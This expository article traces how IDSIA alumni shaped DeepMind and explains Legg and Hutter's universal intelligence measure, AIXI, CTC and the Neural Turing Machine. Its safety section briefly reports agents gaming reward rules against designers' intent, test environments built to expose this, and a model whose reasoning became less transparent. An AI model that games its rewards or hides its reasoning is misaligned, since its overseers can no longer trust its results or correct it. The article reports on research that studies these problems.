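# IDSIA alumni in DeepMind and other leading AI labs

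## IDSIA and where its researchers went

The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA, from its Italian initials) is a small public research institute in Lugano, in the Italian-speaking south of Switzerland. One of its doctoral students, the New Zealander Shane Legg, co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about 500 million dollars, three more people from the institute were working there: Daan Wierstra, Alex Graves and Tom Schaul. Four is a lot of people for one start-up to draw from so small an institute, so one might claim that IDSIA seeded DeepMind's early research culture, meaning the problems the company chose, the tests it trusted and the way it hired and organised its researchers. To judge that claim, we first need to know who was at IDSIA and in what capacity.

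### The institute and its two lines of research

Angelo Dalle Molle founded IDSIA in 1988 through his private foundation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, became its director in 1995. IDSIA became a public institute in 2000, and two universities now share it: the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), also called the University of Lugano, and SUPSI, the region's university of applied sciences. People usually cite a 1997 Business Week ranking as evidence of its standing. According to IDSIA, it ranked fourth in biologically inspired computer science, behind much larger institutions, and in the world's top ten for artificial intelligence as a whole. It was the smallest of those ten, according to the speaker's biography in VideoLectures' *Jurgen Schmidhuber*.

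The money came from basic funding by IDSIA and the Technical University of Munich, and from public grants from Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, according to Schmidhuber's memoir *Deep Learning* (2019, with revisions up to 2026). Two grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for Legg's doctoral research, and he remarked in his thesis that many agencies would not have funded such speculative work.

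Two lines of research at IDSIA are relevant to DeepMind. Schmidhuber worked on neural networks, and Marcus Hutter, who spent some years as a postdoctoral researcher under him, developed a mathematical theory of ideal agents. IDSIA's researchers also did much work unrelated to DeepMind, such as ant colony optimisation, a search method that imitates how ants find short paths.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of the connections, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training sets the weights automatically. In supervised learning, the network receives examples with known answers, such as images of handwritten words with their transcriptions. An algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly in the direction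 that reduces the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate those changes, works backwards from the output, layer by layer. Deep learning is learning in networks with many layers of units.

A recurrent neural network feeds its own state back into itself, so each computation depends on earlier ones. This suits it to speech, handwriting and other sequences, but also makes it hard to train, because the error signal must travel back through every time step and changes in strength at each one. Learning fails if the signal becomes too weak or too strong. Over a hundred steps, multiplying it by 0.9 each time leaves less than a thirty-thousandth of it, while multiplying it by 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's first student, analysed the problem in Munich in 1991. His analysis led to long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with an internal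 path along which the error can flow at constant strength. The main paper on LSTM appeared in 1997. Felix Gers, Graves and others later made many of the improvements to LSTM at IDSIA, with Swiss grants.

In reinforcement learning, an agent is not given the correct answers. It acts, receives a new observation and a number called the reward from its environment, and must learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who predicts the movement of the planets has no effect on them, whereas a chess player's moves change what there is to predict.

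Hutter's theory concerns the best possible agent of that second sort. In the late 1990s he combined a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had begun in the 1960s with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choices whose consequences arrive later. The result, AIXI, is an ideal reinforcement learner that no computer can run, because its definition assumes infinite computing resources. Legg wrote in 2008 that attempts to scale the theory down had not yet produced a practical algorithm that the mainstream of the field had adopted, and that its main use so far was as a tool for studying what very intelligent machines would be like.

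At the time, AIXI was not widely known in universities. It appealed mostly to a community that had adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that can do most cognitive tasks people can do. Definitions still vary: DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and OpenAI as one that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. In the same report, Legg, one of the first people to use the term, disputed that anyone had yet built AGI.

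### Four careers

The four future DeepMind researchers knew one another in Lugano. The best evidence is the acknowledgements in Legg's thesis of June 2008, written before DeepMind existed. Legg thanked a reading group, which included Schaul and Wierstra, for going through most of the text, and he listed Graves among the colleagues whose conversation had helped his research. Schaul and Wierstra were also among the makers of PyBrain, an open-source machine-learning library, according to Schmidhuber's answers to readers' questions collected by FastML.

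Legg had studied Solomonoff's theory before he came to Lugano, writing a master's thesis on it at the University of Auckland in the 1990s. He spent about four years at IDSIA and defended his doctorate on 17 June 2008. After a postdoctoral fellowship in finance, also in Lugano, he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he was a research associate, according to a speaker's biography on the events site Upcoming. He met Hassabis at the university in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the following year.

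Legg is still at DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). A month later, 凤凰网 still gave Legg's title as chief AGI scientist. By then he was also managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for debate about the social effects of AGI, which he leads with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). All three signed the essay introducing the institute on its website.

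Wierstra was a doctoral student of Schmidhuber's who trained LSTM networks by reinforcement learning and by evolutionary search. He joined DeepMind very early. IDSIA calls him "the fourth member of DeepMind", while Schmidhuber calls him "employee number 1". Both descriptions can be true if the three founders count as members but not as employees. Neither gives the date he joined, and they are not independent, because Schmidhuber directed IDSIA.

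Schmidhuber adds that Legg and Wierstra were the first people at DeepMind with both AI publications and doctorates in computer science. That may well be right, but the description is narrow enough to exclude Hassabis, whose doctorate was in neuroscience. Testimony of this kind calls for some caution, because the people who know IDSIA best have a motive to press its claims, and some of those best placed to correct them would rather not discuss Schmidhuber in public. An independent profile, BloombergQuint's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, attributes his obscurity outside academic circles partly to Lugano's isolation in the Alps and mostly to his peers' dislike of him.

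Wierstra eventually left DeepMind to help found H, a French start-up that builds AI agents. He was its chief scientist, according to The Decoder. In August 2024, three months after H raised 220 million dollars, he and two other co-founders, also from DeepMind, left over what the company described as "operational differences" (Leprince-Ringuet, 2024, *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H*).

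Graves reached DeepMind less directly. He studied physics in Edinburgh and mathematics in Cambridge before his doctorate at IDSIA with Schmidhuber, and then held postdoctoral posts in Munich and Toronto, according to *Dr. Alex Graves*, a 2019 speaker's biography from fast.foundation. In Toronto he held a junior fellowship from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, under Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. His homepage from those years, *Alex Graves*, lists recurrent networks, "especially LSTM", first among his interests and includes a 2013 paper with Hinton on using them for speech recognition, so he was still developing what he had worked on at IDSIA.

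Alex Graves had joined DeepMind by February 2014, when USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) listed him among the university's former researchers at the company. He was still a research scientist there in 2019. A copy of Wikipedia's *Alex Graves (computer scientist)* lists the AI company InstaDeep among his institutions, but it gives no date or job title, so it does not establish where he works in late 2026.

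Schaul, who comes from Luxembourg, was the last of the four to reach IDSIA. He took a master's degree in Lausanne in 2005 and worked in Schmidhuber's group from 2007 to 2011, overlapping with Legg's doctoral studies for about a year. From 2011 to 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University with Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning. DeepMind hired him as a senior researcher in 2013. After the sale, he became a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in 2014, his last post with a firm date.

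Graves and Schaul had each worked under a second well-known teacher before they came to London, so not all of the expertise they brought can be credited to IDSIA.

### Whose student, and whose alumnus

Hutter supervised Legg's doctorate, with Schmidhuber as co-advisor. USI's announcement of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Hutter as research advisor and Schmidhuber as co-advisor. The title page of the thesis also names Hutter as supervisor, and Legg thanked him first and at length, for careful readings and detailed comments. IDSIA, however, describes Legg as a doctoral student in Schmidhuber's group, and USI's *Shane Legg is among the TIME 100 most influential people in AI* (2023) says he earned the degree "with Professor Schmidhuber".

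The confusion is understandable, since Hutter had left Switzerland before his student finished. When *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence in December 2007, Legg gave IDSIA as his address, while Hutter gave the Australian National University and NICTA, an Australian research centre. Schmidhuber, Legg's co-advisor and the director of IDSIA, was much closer by, and his description of Legg as a PhD student "from my lab" is fair enough as a statement about where Legg worked.

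Legg's doctorate belongs to Hutter's line of work. The seven chapters of his thesis deal with definitions of intelligence, with AIXI and its limits, and in one case with a learning rule that Legg developed from Hutter's handwritten notes. None is devoted to neural networks, though Legg may have learned about them from the people around him. When Google bought DeepMind, Schmidhuber told the university that he was impressed by how Legg had combined entrepreneurial flair with his knowledge of deep learning.

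It is sensible to count anyone who studied or worked at the institute as an IDSIA alumnus, whichever university awarded their degree. The degree alone doesn't show who worked at IDSIA, because Schmidhuber also held a professorship in Munich from 2004 to 2009 and ran a group there. Legg's doctorate is from Lugano. Schaul received his in 2011 from the Technical University of Munich, jointly with IDSIA, but he also counts because he spent four years at the institute. Graves and Wierstra qualify because they did their doctoral work in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA.

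Hutter also counts as an alumnus because he worked at IDSIA, though he was never a student there. The students he later supervised in Australia do not count, even if their subject began in Lugano. Hochreiter is the most awkward case because LSTM builds on the analysis in his thesis, but he wrote it in Munich four years before Schmidhuber became director of IDSIA, so the thesis does not make him an alumnus. Schmidhuber uses "our team" for both Munich and Lugano, so his accounts of the team's achievements include people and years outside IDSIA.

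### Beyond the first four

Hutter followed his former student to DeepMind. On his homepage, he describes himself as a senior researcher at the company in London and an honorary professor at the Australian National University, and says his research still centres on universal artificial intelligence. He brings the number of confirmed IDSIA alumni at DeepMind to five. He was not part of the group that had gathered there by early 2014, so his arrival did not affect the company's first habits.

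Others stayed closer to IDSIA. In 2014 Schmidhuber co-founded NNAISENSE, an IDSIA spin-off, and became its chief scientist. According to CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, its declared aim was to build the first practical general-purpose AI, much the same ambition that DeepMind had announced. The chief executive, Faustino Gomez, is another of Schmidhuber's former postdoctoral researchers and one of the colleagues Legg thanked in 2008.

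Schmidhuber's latest appointment is as chief scientific advisor to the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which announced it on 24 September 2026 in *The Next Frontier*. He will keep his existing positions, travel to Tokyo regularly, and help guide a new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems that do research on making AI systems better. The company also plans to build world models, which predict the results of an action before the agent takes it. Sakana AI says his early ideas, going back to a 1987 thesis, directly shaped several of its systems. Welcome announcements tend to be generous with credit, so this claim needs checking against the papers on those systems.

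Schmidhuber co-chairs a centre for generative AI at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, according to IAI's undated biography, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. The biography also lists him as scientific director of IDSIA, but this is probably out of date, since by September 2023 USI listed Cesare Alippi as scientific director and Andrea Emilio Rizzoli as director.

Few researchers moved from IDSIA, in Lugano, to AI companies compared with the number who moved between those companies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of where the leading laboratories recruited their staff, describes Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, as the main training ground between 2013 and 2022. Ilya Sutskever left it to co-found OpenAI, Chris Olah left for OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Dario Amodei worked there in 2015 and 2016. IDSIA's confirmed alumni are instead concentrated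 in a single laboratory. Four of the five had joined by early 2014, when the company was young enough for a few people to make a difference.

DeepMind's pull on European researchers has weakened considerably since then. Of the researchers and advanced engineers whom the big AI companies hired in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, 49% went to DeepMind in 2022–23 but only 18.6% did in 2025–26, according to Zeki Data figures cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Current and former staff told Nolan that people had left recently because of frustration, low morale and better offers elsewhere. A growing number of senior researchers have left to start their own companies, as Wierstra had done two years earlier.

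## Legg and Hutter's theory of intelligence, and its use at DeepMind

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg spent years studying how to tell whether one machine is more intelligent than another, a question that anyone trying to build AGI has to face. He and Hutter answered it with a single equation, which they derived from AIXI and published in *Universal Intelligence* in 2007. The equation became central to Legg's doctoral thesis the following year. The thesis won a $10,000 prize, according to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's survey of the field.

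### AIXI and the equation

AIXI starts with no information about its environment, which could be anything from a maze to a game of chess. It considers every computable environment, meaning any that a program could simulate, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

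Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to rate other agents. They collected dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action (or a probability for each action).
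- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, whereas a long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it chooses actions to maximise the weighted sum that defines the score.

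The limit on total reward meant that Legg and Hutter did not have to make an arbitrary choice about how far ahead a good agent should plan. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually make that choice when they decide how much less later rewards should count. Legg and Hutter pointed out that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Favouring simple environments is more controversial. Legg and Hutter justified it by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

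Legg and Hutter knew that Occam's razor can mislead. In one of their examples, a man offers you twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time, and you get each note by answering "yes". When he offers the thirteenth, you would surely say "yes" again, but this time he shoots you. They still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because they take intelligence to mean doing what is likely to succeed given what you know. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the problems we care about are mostly simple.

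The equation strongly favours generality. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would collect a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, so it adds little to the total. Legg and Hutter argued that a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions tend to bring reward would score higher, because it could learn something in almost any environment.

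### Which environments are simple?

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Z | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.0125 = 0.5375, and B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.0875 = 0.4875. A wins because it does well in the simplest environment, although B does better in the other two. Reversing the complexities, so that X takes 3 bits and Z takes 1, makes B win by 0.5625 to 0.2375, though both agents behave as before.

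The complexities can change like this because Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, a universal computer whose language determines how long a program is. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness compared a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, with one resembling Prolog, which is built around logical rules. Environments made of lists would be simpler on the Lisp machine and so count for more.

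The choice of universal machine hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity alone. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the object is. Legg and Hutter cited this result in 2007 and expected the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But in the example above, changes of at most two bits were enough to reverse the ranking, because a two-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four.

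Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be made arbitrarily bad. Their main construction starts with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They then define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else, an outcome they called "hell". Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI starts out nearly certain that it is in that environment.

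AIXI will now do nothing for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing nothing. It will also never learn that the threat is empty, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and while AIXI obeys, the threatening environment produces exactly the same observations as a normal one. A program that only predicts a sequence doesn't have this problem. It sees the next item whatever it predicted, so it can correct itself after a limited number of mistakes.

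An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Any computable agent, even one that never does anything, scores almost the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Leike included these results in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Leike and Hutter acknowledged that such reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that a machine be able to imitate some standard machine with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also would not exclude much. If the agent obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the unnatural machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

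### Turning the definition into a test

An agent's exact score is also incomputable, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Legg and Hutter admitted this and argued that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, but accept that real tests can look for only some patterns. Legg and Hutter suggested that a test of intelligence could likewise use a large sample of environments.

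Legg built such a test with Joel Veness of the University of Alberta. Their 2011 paper gives Legg's address as DeepMind Technologies Ltd. The environments were random programs in BF, an eight-symbol language to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to calculate their complexity. Because some programs might never stop, they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

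They then tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 cycles to learn, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. The random agent scored lowest. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action did better, and two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, did better still. A Q-learning variant using the learning rule that Legg had developed from Hutter's notes ranked second, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, ranked first. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials. Giving it more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

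This answers the objection about computability quite well, because an approximate score can be computed and behaves sensibly for simple agents. It does less to settle the choice of reference machine. Changing details of BF made little difference, but Legg and Veness had tried only one basic language, and they called the dependence on the machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure. Leike and Hutter's later proof is compatible with Legg and Veness's results, since a measure can fail badly on contrived machines and still work on ordinary ones.

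A more practical problem is that random programs do not look much like the world. Legg and Veness found very short programs uninteresting and many longer ones incomprehensible. They suggested a more complex reference machine that resembles reality, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but this would be much harder to build.

### What survived at DeepMind

The 2011 paper directly links the theory to DeepMind. In it Legg, one of the company's founders, was still working on the intelligence measure he had developed in Switzerland, and he gave DeepMind as his affiliation. The paper is weaker evidence about the company as a whole, because the Swiss National Science Foundation supported the research and the only other author worked in Canada.

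DeepMind's later work resembles the theory in three ways: it aimed for generality, measured success by reward, and tested agents on many varied tasks. The use of reward is the weakest evidence of influence, because any company working on reinforcement learning would have measured it. Legg and Hutter wrote that their framework of agents, environments and rewards was not new, since it came from reinforcement learning.

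The evidence for the use of many tasks is better. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) used universal intelligence as the starting point for a test based on games. They noted that the original measure is incomputable and suggested replacing its notion of simplicity with Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which also accounts for a program's running time. So researchers at IDSIA had connected Legg's theory with games before DeepMind built DQN, the system that learned Atari games from screen pixels. That makes an influence plausible, but AI researchers had already used games as tests for decades.

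Of the theory's ideas, generality has the clearest connection to DeepMind's work, through *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper classifies systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. Performance levels run from 0, no AI, to 5, where a system outperforms all humans. Level 4 requires a system to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The paper placed Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, at level 4 as narrow systems, but listed no general system at that level. Other researchers have used the scheme to plan their own work, as in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

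The 2007 measure and the 2023 scheme are both based on what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside, and Deep Blue counts as powerful but narrow under both. Legg seems to have given up most of the mathematics by 2023, as the later scheme has no sum over environments, Kolmogorov complexity or single score. It also compares machines with people, which Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided because they wanted a scale for any possible machine. They even wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a person, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

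In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg said that progress towards AGI is hard to measure because AGI is by definition general. He favoured testing a machine on a broad range of human cognitive abilities, while people kept looking for things that they could do and the machine could not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, builds on *Levels of AGI* by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

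### Forecasts

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was again leaving his prediction for human-level AI unchanged. His probability distribution peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war happened first.

Legg's more recent forecasts distinguish "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". He discussed them with the mathematician Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025). Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

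Legg still put the chance at 50% in September 2026, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just announced the age of AGI after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed. Legg thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI. His recent dates are close to his old ones, but "human-level AI" in 2011 may have meant something more demanding than minimal AGI does now, so they are not necessarily a single forecast.

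### From risk to safety research

Legg was worried about AI before DeepMind existed. In the conclusion of his thesis, he argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. This follows from his definition of intelligence, since a machine that can achieve almost any goal in almost any environment would be very hard to stop. He thought careful preparation might avert a disaster and even bring great prosperity.

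He was more specific in 2011, when Alexander Kruel interviewed him for LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI, he said it might be 5% or 50% and that nobody had a good estimate. He was sceptical about trying to prove an AI safe before anyone knew how it would work. He argued that abstract analysis would be shaky because researchers could not even agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it.

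In Legg and Hutter's equation for universal intelligence, the environment supplies the reward, and an agent is intelligent if it collects a lot of it. In practice, someone has to write a rule for giving rewards, and an agent may satisfy the rule in ways its designers never wanted. DeepMind's safety research later worked on this problem.

Legg co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper that offered a partial solution for tasks where it is hard to write a reward rule by hand. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for training the agent. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is one such task. AI companies later used the same approach to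 train chatbots.

Jan Leike, another of the authors, had joined DeepMind after finishing his doctorate with Hutter at the Australian National University. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which he and Legg co-wrote with others the same year, presents a set of small test environments. In several of these, the reward that the agent sees differs from a hidden score that represents what the designers want. Their co-authors on the paper included Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students in Australia, and Laurent Orseau, who had published with Hutter on the theory of ideal agents. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

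None of these three was an IDSIA alumnus. Veness and Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's Australian students, also joined DeepMind, and they weren't IDSIA alumni either. Their careers are evidence that DeepMind valued people who knew Hutter's theory, and Legg's presence there may well explain why.

Legg has stayed involved in safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he wrote with about thirty colleagues, sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from people misusing AI and from AI systems knowingly acting against their developers' intentions. The paper takes its definition of AGI from *Levels of AGI* and concentrates on systems at level 4, so Legg's work on measuring AI shaped the scope of the safety plan. It is hard to say how much of such a long paper is his, but the company also named him as leader of its AGI Safety Council, which analyses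 the risks of AGI.

In a Financial Times interview in September 2026, Legg argued that safety measures have to keep pace with what AI systems can do. He called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models without pausing development "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg is managing editor for the DeepMind Institute, and two of his co-authors on the 2025 paper, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, wrote one of its first essays. They criticised GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, and suggested that regulation could help where competition discourages companies from keeping their models' reasoning readable.

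## The learning methods of Graves, Wierstra and Schaul

Legg brought Hutter's theory to DeepMind. Graves, Wierstra and Schaul came from Schmidhuber's side of IDSIA, where researchers built learning systems and tested them on data. All three published well-known methods before and after joining DeepMind. Graves's later work grew fairly directly out of his earlier work, while Wierstra and Schaul changed their methods much more.

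### Graves: LSTM and CTC

LSTM was several years old when Graves began working on it. It keeps the error signal at constant strength by means of memory cells, which in their simplest form follow the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + g × i(t)

Here x is the stored number, i is the new input, and g is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the context. While the gate is at 0, the stored number stays the same. Each step multiplies the old value by exactly 1, so the error signal neither shrinks nor grows on its way back. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) used this design to solve artificial tasks with long time lags that no earlier recurrent network had solved. Around 2000, researchers at IDSIA added a "forget gate", which lets the network clear the stored number.

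Besides remembering, another obstacle to transcribing speech was that standard training required a correct label for every time step. A transcript doesn't show where each sound begins and ends, so someone had to mark the boundaries first. Most systems of the time relied on hidden Markov models, an older statistical technique, and used neural networks at most to classify short stretches of sound. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) made it unnecessary to mark the boundaries. All four authors gave IDSIA as an address.

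Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) works as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into short frames.
2. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every label and to one extra symbol, the blank, which means "no label here".
3. A path is a choice of one symbol for each frame. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols.
4. To turn a path into text, merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks.
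5. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that collapse to it.

Suppose there are two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4.

| Path | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | a |
| a, blank | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| blank, a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| blank, blank | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | (nothing) |

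The text "a" has a probability of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. It makes no difference whether the sound filled both frames or only one.

The blank also makes double letters possible. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the example of "feed", which would become "fed" if the network could only merge repeats. *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, an online guide, explains that two identical letters in a row need a blank between them. The path f, e, blank, e, d gives "feed".

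Real recordings have too many paths to list. With 100 frames, about 1.4 billion paths collapse to "cat". Graves and colleagues adapted a shortcut from hidden Markov models. They put a blank before, after and between the letters, which gives seven positions for "cat". The algorithm then moves through the frames and records the total probability of all the paths that have reached each position in each frame, which takes only 700 numbers. A second pass works backwards from the end of the recording, and together the two passes give each symbol's share of the total in each frame.

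The network learns from those shares. In the two-frame example, the paths with "a" in the first frame contribute 0.60 of the 0.84, or 71%. If "a" is the correct text, training raises the network's probability for "a" in that frame from 0.6 towards 0.71. The network thus learns on its own where to place the labels.

Finding the most probable text with a trained network is harder. A quick method is to take the most probable symbol in each frame, but this can fail. If the probabilities in the example were 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank in both frames, the most probable path would be two blanks, at 0.36, but the most probable text would be "a", at 0.64. Graves and colleagues knew of no efficient method that always found the most probable text, so they used approximations.

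Graves and colleagues tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, by training a network on 4,620 recordings to identify 61 kinds of speech sound. The network was a bidirectional LSTM, which uses both earlier and later sounds as context. It did better than a hidden Markov model and a hybrid that combined a hidden Markov model with a bidirectional LSTM. They stressed that any other recurrent architecture could have replaced LSTM, though the simpler ones they tried gave worse results.

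In 2009, LSTM networks trained with CTC won three competitions in French, Farsi and Arabic handwriting at ICDAR, a conference on document analysis. Schmidhuber credits Graves's efforts for these wins and calls them the first by a recurrent network in international competitions. These wins are much easier to check than his claims about influence. He also says that LSTM with CTC dramatically improved Google's speech recognition on Android phones in 2015.

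CTC has the clearest record of use today among the methods the three men worked on. Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*, used it to transfer the abilities of large speech models to smaller ones, and Yang (2025) improved the way CTC systems work with separate language models. *CR-CTC* (2024) lists both CTC and Graves's Transducer of 2012 among the prominent methods in speech recognition. CTC predicts each frame's symbol independently, a weakness the Transducer corrects by adding a network that takes the previous labels into account.

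### Graves: the Neural Turing Machine

At DeepMind, Graves returned to the problem of memory. An LSTM stores information in the same cells that do its computing, so storing more requires more cells, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of cells. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave the network a separate memory. A neural network called the controller reads from and writes to a table of numbers, which can be given more rows without adding weights. In their experiments, the table had 128 rows of 20 numbers.

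An ordinary computer reads one address at a time. Backpropagation can't easily train a network to do that, because the choice of address can't change by a small amount. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads every row of its memory at once and takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. If a row that holds 10 has a weight of 0.9 and a row that holds 0 has a weight of 0.1, the result is 9. A small change in the weights changes the result slightly, so backpropagation can calculate which changes would reduce the network's error.

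Writing has two stages, erasing and adding, an idea that Graves and colleagues took from the gates in LSTM. Suppose a row holds 5 and the controller outputs 3 to replace it. At full weight, the machine erases the 5 and adds 3. At a weight of one half, it erases half of the 5 and adds half of the 3, which leaves 4.

The controller can find a row by its content or by its position. To search by content, it produces a pattern and gives the most weight to the rows that resemble that pattern. To search by position, it shifts its previous weights along the table, for example by one row. Training usually makes the weights concentrate on very few rows.

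In the main experiment, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit patterns followed by an end marker, and had to reproduce the sequence without further input. It trained on sequences of 1 to 20 patterns. The Neural Turing Machine learned much faster than a plain LSTM, and it then copied sequences of 30 and 50 patterns with very few mistakes. With 120 patterns, it duplicated one of them, which shifted every later pattern by one place. The LSTM was almost perfect up to 20 patterns but got rapidly worse beyond that.

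Graves and colleagues looked at the memory to see how the machine did this. It wrote each pattern to the next row, then went back to the first and read them in order, much as a human programmer would have it do. This explains why it could handle longer sequences than it had trained on, until it ran out of rows.

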